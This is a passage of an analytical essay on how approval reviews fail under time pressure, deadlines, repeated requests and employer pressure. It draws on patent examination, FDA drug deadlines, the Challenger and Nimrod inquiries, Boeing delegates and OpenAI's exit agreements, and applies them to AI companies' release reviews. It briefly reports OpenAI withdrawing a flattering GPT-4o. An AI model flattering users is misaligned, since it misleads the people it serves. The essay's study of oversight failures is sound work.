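The effect was large. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), examiners at one of the senior grades had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior one. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling every examiner's time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That figure is a projection, because no one has tested a doubled allowance. A promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks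 the examiner's work, and the effects of those changes are hard to separate from the effect of having less time.

Cutting review time can lead to more wrongful approvals. Suppose an examiner who hasn't yet found a flaw is equally likely to find it in each further hour, and the full time allowance is enough to catch 80% of flawed applications. Halving the allowance would then raise the share of flawed applications that get through from 20% to 45%. For the careful reviewer of AI models in the earlier example, the same change would raise the chance that an approved model is unacceptable from 2.3% to 5%.

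Lack of time leads examiners to grant bad patents because an application succeeds unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it. If applicants had to prove that their inventions were new, hurried examiners would refuse good applications instead. AI companies use both rules. Where a company treats a model as over a capability threshold when in doubt, as OpenAI says it has done, a rushed evaluation should lead to stronger safeguards. But where a launch goes ahead unless somebody objects, as with patents, a shorter review means that fewer objections arrive in time. A company can therefore protect its reviews from haste by changing what happens when time runs out, as well as by allowing more days.

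The 19-point estimate cannot be used this way. A patent examiner reads and searches largely alone, whereas an AI company can automate part of its testing, as OpenAI did when it shortened its schedule. Patent law also has a long record of rulings on what counts as new, which makes it possible to judge that an extra patent was a bad one, but there is no similar record for judging which AI releases were mistakes.

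The small number of cases is an even bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a tighter schedule had raised a company's approval rate from 80% to 90%, a researcher would need about 200 decisions on each schedule. Patent examiners make that many decisions very quickly. An AI company might never make that many, and if it did, its models and tests would have changed many times by then.

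### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Examiners have a set amount of time for each application, but reviewers of AI models more often face a fixed deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for its drug reviews since 1992, when Congress set them in return for letting the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The agency had six months to review "priority" drugs, which offered a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months to review the rest. Congress cut the twelve months to ten in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

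In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the new law, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, its chances had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the first deadline and moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly caused the peak.

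Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs from the deadline years once they were on sale. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to other drugs | Approximate 95% range |
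|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of one form or dose of the drug | 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges, derived from the published standard errors, are wide because these events affect few drugs. The last result is compatible with no effect.

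Haste is one explanation for the pattern. Another is that reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and spend all the time they have on worrying ones, in which case drugs with hidden problems would bunch before the deadline even if nobody hurried. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching drugs that looked alike on paper, but acknowledged that data of this kind can't exclude every alternative. Their comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably among the hardest cases, and this somewhat strengthens their argument.

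They also suggested where the harm might arise. Reviewers settle the wording of a drug's label at the end of the process, and FDA staff had told a government inspector in 2003 that deadlines made them rush it. Drugs under the deadline rules were also less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. A deadline could therefore do harm without changing the approval decision, by giving doctors a worse account of the risks. An AI company similarly finishes its safeguards and system card shortly before a launch, so a study of the effect of launch dates should examine the conditions attached to an approval as well as the approval itself.

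### The dispute over the drug data

Daniel Carpenter had first made the case for a link between deadlines and safety problems in a 2008 article with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, which FDA officials disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the longer 2012 study contained several clear errors in the data and left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the errors and accounted for those differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli had also criticized the 2008 article.

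The FDA has an interest in showing that its deadlines do no harm, and Carpenter and his co-authors have an interest in defending a finding they have published twice. But these interests don't show who is right about when the FDA approved a particular drug.

An invented example shows how a few corrections could overturn the result. Suppose 100 of the 337 drugs won approval just before a deadline and eight of those were later withdrawn, compared with three of the other 237. The odds of withdrawal are then 6.8 times as high for the deadline group, and the difference is statistically significant. Now suppose two of the eight had the wrong approval date and belong in the other group. The odds ratio falls to about 3, and the difference is no longer significant. The two sides could therefore reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same list without either acting in bad faith.

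A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because with so few withdrawals a study could easily miss a doubling of the risk. There is good evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Whether they also led to more dangerous approvals remains open, so these studies don't prove that rushed AI reviews are unsafe.

The test for bunching would not work at an AI company, where approval normally comes just before the launch because the company waits for approval to launch. Congress set the FDA's deadlines for whole classes of drugs before anyone knew which drugs would be difficult to review, while an AI company picks a launch date for each model and can move it. A more useful record would show the launch date the company planned when it finished training the model, and whether the company postponed it when the tests went badly.

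Drug regulators can also learn about their mistakes much more easily than AI safety reviewers can. Doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects, though not all of them, and each report names a drug. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users could see what was wrong. If a model had instead helped someone plan an attack, the company might never have learned which model was involved or that an approval had been mistaken. The FDA dispute remains unsettled despite evidence from hundreds of drugs and a national reporting system, so a few dozen AI releases are unlikely to settle a similar one.

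### Patent applicants who can ask again

In the earlier calculation, repeated requests could raise the risk of a wrongful approval from 10% to as much as 41%. Such requests are routine at the US patent office. An examiner can issue a "final" rejection, but the applicant can restart the process by filing a "continuing" application, so Righi et al. point out in *Continuing patent applications at the USPTO* that the office can never finally reject an application. Continuing applications made up a fifth of the almost 600,000 filings they describe.

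This gives the office a reason to give in to determined applicants, because refusing them brings the file back and adds to the backlog, while granting the patent usually closes the file. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, by Frakes and Wasserman, therefore proposes limiting how many times an applicant can file for the same invention and giving examiners more time.

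Persistence is only one reason a later application might succeed. Applicants often respond to a rejection by amending their claims, the sentences that define what the patent would cover. For example, an applicant who first claimed every folding chair may claim only a new kind of hinge after the examiner finds an older folding chair. The examiner may then grant the patent because the claim is narrower, without having yielded. The first rejection could also have been a mistake that the second round corrected.

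Many continuing patent applications aren't attempts to reverse a refusal. Righi et al. found that applicants react strongly to notice that the office is about to grant a patent, and file again. They use the further application to shape their claims over time, particularly for valuable technologies and when the future is uncertain.

The same problem affects attempts to count how often repeated applications succeed. More than two thirds of the applications that inventors filed in January 2001 led to at least one patent. Correcting for continuing applications gives a much higher allowance rate, which rose from 69% in 1984 to 95% in 2000. But the correction treats some applications as repeats when they cover a different part of the original filing. Critics objected that these were not second attempts at the same claims, so the 95% overstates how often the office reversed its decision.

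The available research doesn't show how many later grants resulted from persistence and how many from improved applications. Comparing amended with unamended applications would not fully separate the two. Suppose that examiners granted 50% of the applications resubmitted with narrower claims and 20% of those resubmitted unchanged. Persistence might not explain all of the 20%, because applicants who refuse to change anything may be the ones with the best reason to think the examiner was wrong. A clean test would resubmit a random sample of refused applications word for word and have someone who didn't know their history judge which refusals had been right.

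An AI company's refusal to release a model isn't final either. OpenAI can present a later version of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for approval. Releasing the model to fewer customers, or without the ability that worried the reviewers, would be the equivalent of narrowing a patent claim. Repeated requests may put more pressure on reviewers at an AI company than on patent examiners, because the person asking is a colleague and may ask again the same afternoon. A patent applicant has to file papers and pay a fee to try again, and the papers record what changed between the refusal and the grant.

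## Accident inquiries into approvals that failed

Few companies record what changed between a refusal and an approval, but after a fatal accident, investigators can sometimes reconstruct it by questioning everyone involved and collecting their papers. Two inquiries did this in unusual detail. One examined the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which killed its crew of seven, and the other examined the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006.

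### The evening before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Yet when Thiokol's head of booster programs, Joe Kilminster, certified the boosters as ready on 9 January 1986, the certificate contained no mention of the O-rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

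On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first of the two seals and left jet-black soot behind it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that colder rubber would seal too slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

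Thiokol and NASA began a teleconference at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. After the engineers presented their charts, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked Kilminster for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the engineers' advice.

NASA officials attacked the reasoning behind Thiokol's objection. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch over the objection. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy objected to setting a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and later conceded that he might have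 asked whether NASA was supposed to wait until April.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had found the recommendation unacceptable and had asked for a reassessment. Mulloy denied directing one.

With the line on mute, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision among themselves. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching and that nobody polled him.

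At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and recommended the launch. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy and Mulloy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it at 11:45 p.m.

The managers had found one argument in the half hour. Tests had shown that an O-ring would still seal with large pieces cut out of it, which suggested that it could withstand about three times the worst erosion so far. But Mulloy testified that Thiokol had run its full-scale tests of damaged seals at ordinary temperatures, so they provided little evidence about whether cold rubber would seal.

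At 5 a.m. the next morning, Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it, and Lucas saw the signed fax. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed launching below 53°F, but he understood that everybody now agreed, and he passed nothing on. Late the previous night, Mulloy had discussed the booster recovery ships with Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program. He did not mention the O-rings, which he regarded as an issue to be settled at his own level. Neither Aldrich nor the official above him heard of Thiokol's objection before the launch.

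### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Lund told the Presidential Commission that he changed his mind because the burden of proof had reversed. He said Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not prove that the motor would fail. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

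Inconclusive data would have stopped the launch under the usual rule but allowed it under the new one, so the launch could be approved without anyone falsifying a result or ordering an engineer to lie. The new standard was also nearly impossible to meet. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly couldn't have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them didn't. Even if the cold had given the launch a hypothetical 20% chance of disaster, four out of five such launches would have succeeded.

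A second contractor, Rockwell, had the same problem at a 9 a.m. meeting. Rockwell had built the orbiter and was worried that ice on the launch pad would fly up and damage the shuttle. The head of its shuttle division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to fly. His representative at the meeting said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a caution, not as an insistence on delay. The commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but criticised NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

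If doubt is a reason for stronger safeguards under an AI company's rules, an outsider can check whether the company still treated it as one the night before the launch.

### Vaughan's rival account

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her own investigation that same year and came to disagree. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she attributed the accident to a mistake rather than misconduct.

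She had at first considered misconduct a real possibility. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explaining that misconduct, as she defined it, required rule violations, so she started with those the commission had identified. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, she found that managers had broken no rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives.

Vaughan traced the disaster to the years before the launch. When engineers found signs of danger in the joints, they acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. At the next review, they compared new damage with what they had accepted before, so the standard fell a little each time without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case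 Study*, NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because its repeated fixes seemed to work.

The commission's own evidence supports much of this. After a seal eroded badly in 1985, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich discovered after the accident that the booster project had not been classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to his office. An early readiness review had quantified the erosion, but later ones noted only that it had recurred and was not a concern.

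A run of safe flights is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been about 5%.

Vaughan's account explains why NASA's managers were so calm about the O-rings, which is hard to understand if they knew they were gambling. It explains the teleconference less well. Hardy thought the discussion was typical of many readiness reviews, but Lund and Boisjoly both testified that it reversed the usual burden of proof. If they were right, at least one important norm was not followed that evening.

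The two accounts call for different ways of detecting an empty approval. If pressure made people sign against their own judgement, investigators can detect it by comparing people's private views with what they signed. If Vaughan is right, the two may match, and the file for any single launch will look sound. Investigators then have to review several years of files and check whether the original standard would have allowed the latest approval.

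At an AI company, this means applying old capability thresholds to new models. Anthropic adopted a much higher threshold for automated research in February 2026, just as it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the old one. Anthropic made the change openly, and the old threshold may have been too low to indicate real danger. But if Anthropic raises the threshold again when the next model gets close to it, that explanation will be less convincing.

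### How BAE Systems compiled the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand after leaked fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined why the aircraft's safety case had not identified the danger. The government had commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to conduct the review. He spent some 20 months on it, reading thousands of documents and hearing hundreds of witnesses, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* notes that he had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises, so he depended more on cooperation than a full public inquiry would have.

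Britain began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in 2002, when the Nimrod had been flying for about 30 years. BAE Systems, a defence company, prepared the Nimrod's case with the ministry's project team for the aircraft. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights Haddon-Cave's description of the work as an "archaeological" exercise, in which the compilers dug up old design documents instead of doing a new analysis of the aircraft.

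According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems rushed the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73 was in both groups. It covered the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, the probable cause of XV230's loss. The danger was therefore on the list, but nobody had properly assessed it.

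When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, the ministry's staff did not learn how much was unfinished. The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard" and made only vague recommendations for further work. But the ministry's team could have found out by reading the reports carefully, and it signed them off without doing so. The team's leader had taken part in a meeting in August 2004 that categorised the hazards.

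QinetiQ, a defence technology company, endorsed the safety case as independent adviser, which made the case look independently checked when it was not. Haddon-Cave gave QinetiQ "a share of responsibility", smaller than that of BAE Systems or the ministry. Three of his findings help to explain the endorsement. BAE Systems gave both QinetiQ and the ministry a misleading impression of how it had assessed the hot pipes, according to News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. QinetiQ's staff didn't ask the questions that would have corrected that impression. The ministry had also never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor, so it was unclear who was supposed to audit the case.

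Someone who signs an approval can also be asserting very little. A UK Ministry of Defence procedure distinguishes three ways to approve a safety case report. To "agree" is to accept that the report fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows. To "endorse" is to assert that it complies with policy and good practice, and to "authorise" is to allow its issue and accept responsibility. Someone who knew almost nothing about an aircraft's fuel system could truthfully "agree" to a report on it. An AI company that publishes a list of approvers should therefore publish what each was asserting.

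### Why the exercise was only paperwork

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone already assumes a system is safe, people treat a hazard that nobody has assessed as unfinished paperwork and hurry to complete it, which makes their approval very close to a rubber stamp.

In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave applied Vaughan's idea to the aircraft's fuel leaks, which the RAF had come to regard as normal. In another, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he listed the habits behind what he calls "paper safety", including assuming at the outset that a system is safe, doing the work only to comply with a rule, and auditing only the process. An auditor who checked only the process would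 have found that the Nimrod had a safety case, an independent adviser and the required signatures.

*The Nimrod Review* also describes a ministry under financial pressure, with a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years. It cites a 1998 report that warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force. The website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that the decline began earlier and that Haddon-Cave ignored audits that showed this. The criticism affects who in the ministry was to blame, but the work on the hazards was unfinished regardless of when the decline began.

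The two companies said little when the report was published. QinetiQ said it needed time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems' statement that the cause "will never finally be determined". That statement was about how the fire started, on which Haddon-Cave and an earlier RAF inquiry agreed. Haddon-Cave called BAE Systems "a company in denial". Even if both inquiries were wrong about the fire, the company had still left 40% of the hazards open.

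### Traces in the files

Both inquiries relied on papers that people had written before the accident, when nobody knew which details would matter:

| Trace | Challenger | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts that don't match | Lund's chart against launching below 53°F, and Kilminster's fax a few hours later | The hazards still open in BAE Systems' work, and the impression it gave at the handover |
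| A known danger missing from an approval | Readiness certificates with no mention of O-rings | A completed sign-off while H73 was still open |
| Unfinished business that piles up | Six waivers of a launch constraint | 40% of hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" |
| A warning reclassified or never classified | O-ring erosion that no longer counted as an anomaly | H73, which had no risk category |

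Anyone could have seen from the papers alone that the work behind the Nimrod approval was incomplete, by counting the hazards still listed as open. Outside reviewers similarly found a gap in DeepMind's safety case by reading it.

The Challenger documents would have been harder to interpret. Anyone who saw both Lund's chart and Kilminster's fax would know that Thiokol had changed its recommendation, but not that the engineers still objected. Everything known about the private discussion, including the remark about hats, comes from people who were in the room. An evaluator who can read an AI company's documents but can't talk freely to its staff, as under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, would be much more likely to detect a failure like Nimrod's than one like Challenger's.

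### Hindsight and the approvals that turned out well

These inquiries took place only because people died. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 approvals are rubber stamps and the rest are genuine assessments, and that accidents follow 2% of the rubber stamps and 0.25% of the genuine assessments. That makes four accidents after rubber stamps and two after genuine assessments. Investigators who study all six will find that two thirds followed rubber stamps, although only a fifth of all approvals were rubber stamps. They will never examine the 196 rubber stamps that did no harm.

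The Challenger record contains a few such cases. All six flights for which Mulloy waived the launch constraint landed safely. The Presidential Commission also found that ice had not caused the accident, so NASA's questionable handling of Rockwell's warning would probably have gone unnoticed if the O-rings had held. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave found faults in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases. Presumably, most of that equipment never killed anyone through a fault its safety case had missed. This suggests that empty safety cases were common, but it doesn't show how common they were.

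Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. At the time, NASA's engineers knew of the leak at 75°F and of two tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F, though not in a real joint. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that officials told the hearings Thiokol's data "didn't hold together". Mulloy testified that his project dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich. If a manager hears 100 equally worrying objections and two are right, each has a 2% chance of being right when the manager hears it. After an accident, the inquiry examines one of those two already knowing that it was right.

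This is only a partial defence of the managers. Thiokol didn't need to show that disaster was likely, because a delay of a few hours or days would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew. But the same point is a good reason to distrust what people say afterwards about what they would have done. NASA's launch director told the commission he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the concern. The leader of the Nimrod project team told an inquest that he would not have passed the aircraft as safe if he had known what he learned later, according to a BBC report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Hardly anyone would say otherwise after a fatal accident. Lucas, too, was certain that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Asked again, he said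 his attitude would have been different with "the advantage" of that week's testimony, which nobody had on the night before the launch.

An AI company could avoid both problems by investigating approvals that had no bad outcome. Each year it could choose a few past releases at random and have outsiders reconstruct how each was approved, as the two inquiries did, using every draft and a private interview with each reviewer. If a fifth of its approvals were rubber stamps, a sample of ten would include at least one 89% of the time. The investigators should judge each file before learning how the model behaved after release. That would be easier with the many smaller updates and internal deployments that outsiders hardly notice than with a famous model.

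## How employment affects a reviewer's freedom to refuse

Reviewers may speak frankly in a private interview with outside investigators, but most then go back to work for the company whose launch they assessed. The company pays them, decides whether to promote them and can dismiss them, and they know this without a manager mentioning it. The best evidence on how much this power matters comes from Boeing, whose employees approve its aircraft on the government's behalf. The evidence from AI companies is thinner and comes mostly from former employees who disagree with the company about why they left.

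### What a reviewer stands to lose

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, which employees earn in stages over several years and forfeit the unearned part of if they leave. Suppose a reviewer has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that refusing to approve a launch would raise the chance of losing their job by five percentage points. Refusing then has an expected cost of $100,000. Shares can also discourage refusal even if nobody retaliates. If the reviewer owns $5 million in shares in total and a delayed launch would lower the price by 2%, refusing costs another $100,000. Guaranteeing the reviewer's job would remove the first cost but not the second.

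Promotion can make a company's senior reviewers more lenient as a group, even if no reviewer feels pressure or changes their mind. Suppose half of the junior reviewers are strict and half are lenient, and the lenient ones are twice as likely to be promoted because product teams speak well of them. Two thirds of those promoted will be lenient. After a second round of promotions at the same odds, the share will be 80%.

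Whoever appoints reviewers can also remove them quietly. OpenAI's leadership can drop a troublesome member of its Safety Advisory Group by not renewing their one-year term, which attracts less attention than a dismissal.

Loyalty to colleagues also makes it harder to refuse, because a refusal can waste months of their work. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Some may have signed to protect the value of their shares, but a reviewer at OpenAI who wants to block one of Altman's launches still knows that most colleagues supported him against the board.

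Confidentiality terms become important when executives overrule a reviewer's refusal. The reviewer can then accept the decision, resign, or tell someone outside the company. If a contract forbids telling anyone, executives can override the objection with few consequences, and both sides know this when the reviewer raises it.

### Boeing employees who approve Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve designs and tests on its behalf under Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing pays about 1,000 of these delegates, but in this role they must represent the FAA's interests. On large aircraft projects, delegates routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

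A Boeing delegate can turn to a regulator that has the legal power to withhold approval. A safety reviewer at an AI company usually has no comparable regulator, so refusing should be somewhat easier for Boeing's delegates.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a whistleblower gave congressional investigators the results of a survey that Boeing had run in November 2016, at the height of its work to certify the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that over 520 delegates took part and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. In their comments, delegates mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the "dual role" of people who also serve as Boeing's technical experts. The Wall Street Journal reported a warning in the survey material about conflict when employees "are asked to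 develop and then approve" the same proposal.

Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But committee leaders DeFazio and Larsen pointed out that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. If both figures are right, at least 26% of respondents knew how to report pressure but were worried about doing so. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, said the company trained managers in how to treat delegates, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. Muilenburg acknowledged competitive pressure but said it never took priority over safety.

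In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on delegates, according to Claims Journal (2020). In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of such pressure at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

### Feeling pressure and giving way to it

The 2016 survey can't show how many approvals would have been refusals without the pressure. Suppose 39% of reviewers at one company feel pressure and all resist it, while 10% at another feel it and all give in. The first company would look nearly four times as bad in a survey, even though pressure changed decisions only at the second.

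Engineers also disagree about what counts as undue pressure. A manager who asks every morning when a test will be finished may seem threatening to one delegate and impatient to another. Reviewers who sincerely adopt their employer's view, as participants did in the conflict-of-interest experiments described earlier, may not notice any pressure, and so have none to report. The survey was a good reason to re-examine some of the delegates' approvals, starting with those from the teams that complained most.

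A company could ask its reviewers whether they had approved anything in the past year that they would otherwise have refused. Few would want to admit it, but an old survey technique protects those who do. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on tails, so a "yes" incriminates nobody. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from those who tossed heads and the other 10 from the half who answered honestly, so the true figure is about 20%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about six points either way. With 16, the number in Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6, it is 48 points, which is too wide for the result to be useful. The technique would therefore suit Boeing much better than any one AI company, unless several companies pooled their reviewers' answers.

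### Boeing's reforms and the 2024 expert panel

A 2020 law required the FAA to appoint expert advisers for delegates at the largest manufacturers. Boeing's chief safety officer, Tom Galantowicz, told Aviation Week that every Boeing delegate now had at least one direct contact at the agency. Boeing also moved the delegates with the most certification work into groups whose supervisors had regulatory experience. In 2022, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five and asked for better protection against interference. A 2024 law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, made ethics training compulsory for delegates.

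Boeing's surveys suggest that conditions improved:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the survey | Boeing | Boeing | Integrity Lab, an outside firm that Boeing hired |
| Delegates who answered | Over 520 | 60% of about 1,000 | 71% of about 1,000 |
| Had experienced undue pressure or interference | 39% | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Worried about the consequences of reporting it | 29% | 37.1% | 24.1% |

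Missing answers alone probably don't explain the fall in reported interference. Even if all of the delegates who didn't answer the 2022 survey had experienced interference, the overall share would have been 39%, still slightly below the share among those who answered in 2019. The wording is a more serious problem, because Integrity Lab worked with the FAA on new questions. Delegates may also have answered an outside firm differently from their employer. These changes could explain some of the fall.

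Fear of reporting fell much less than interference did. By 2022, more delegates worried about retaliation than had experienced any interference. People may judge the danger partly by what happened to a colleague years ago, which would explain the gap. The gap also suggests that a company can't restore reviewers' confidence just by behaving well for a year or two.

Congress had also ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel met from March 2023, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that Boeing's restructuring had reduced opportunities for retaliation against delegates. But retaliation remained possible, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings, and the report found that this affected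 how well delegates could do their job. Delegates questioned whether the reporting systems would protect them. The Air Current notes that interviewees gave examples of "unintended consequences" after people raised concerns about interference. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

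Boeing had changed who supervised the delegates, but it could still hurt them through its pay and furlough decisions. The panel found that this created an opportunity for retaliation, but did not count cases of it. The opportunity remained five years after the second crash, despite scrutiny from Congress, the regulator and the press. An AI company that moves its safety team to another part of the organisation and announces that it is now independent has probably achieved less than Boeing did.

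### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade signatories to reveal that it existed.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision on vested shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to do so. His signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many documents. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

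The clause made it much more expensive to leave and speak out. A reviewer with $3 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones would lose $1 million by leaving quietly, but could lose $4 million by leaving and criticising OpenAI. After the company withdrew the clause, the reviewer would lose $1 million either way. Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise the company. Few people would do that, and there is no public record of those who wouldn't.

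The agreements applied when people left, so they aren't evidence that anyone still employed approved a model against their own judgement. Some staff may not have known what they would have to sign. But a reviewer who did know would have realised that resigning in public, the last threat available to them, might cost them most of their savings.

### Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

According to Fortune (2024), about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months before August 2024. Kokotajlo told the magazine that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. People leave for many reasons, including better offers, but departures on this scale deprive the remaining reviewers of the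 colleagues most likely to support an objection. Those who stay may also conclude that objecting ends in resignation.

Two dismissals that spring are harder to interpret. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported this in The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. It wasn't clear what had leaked.

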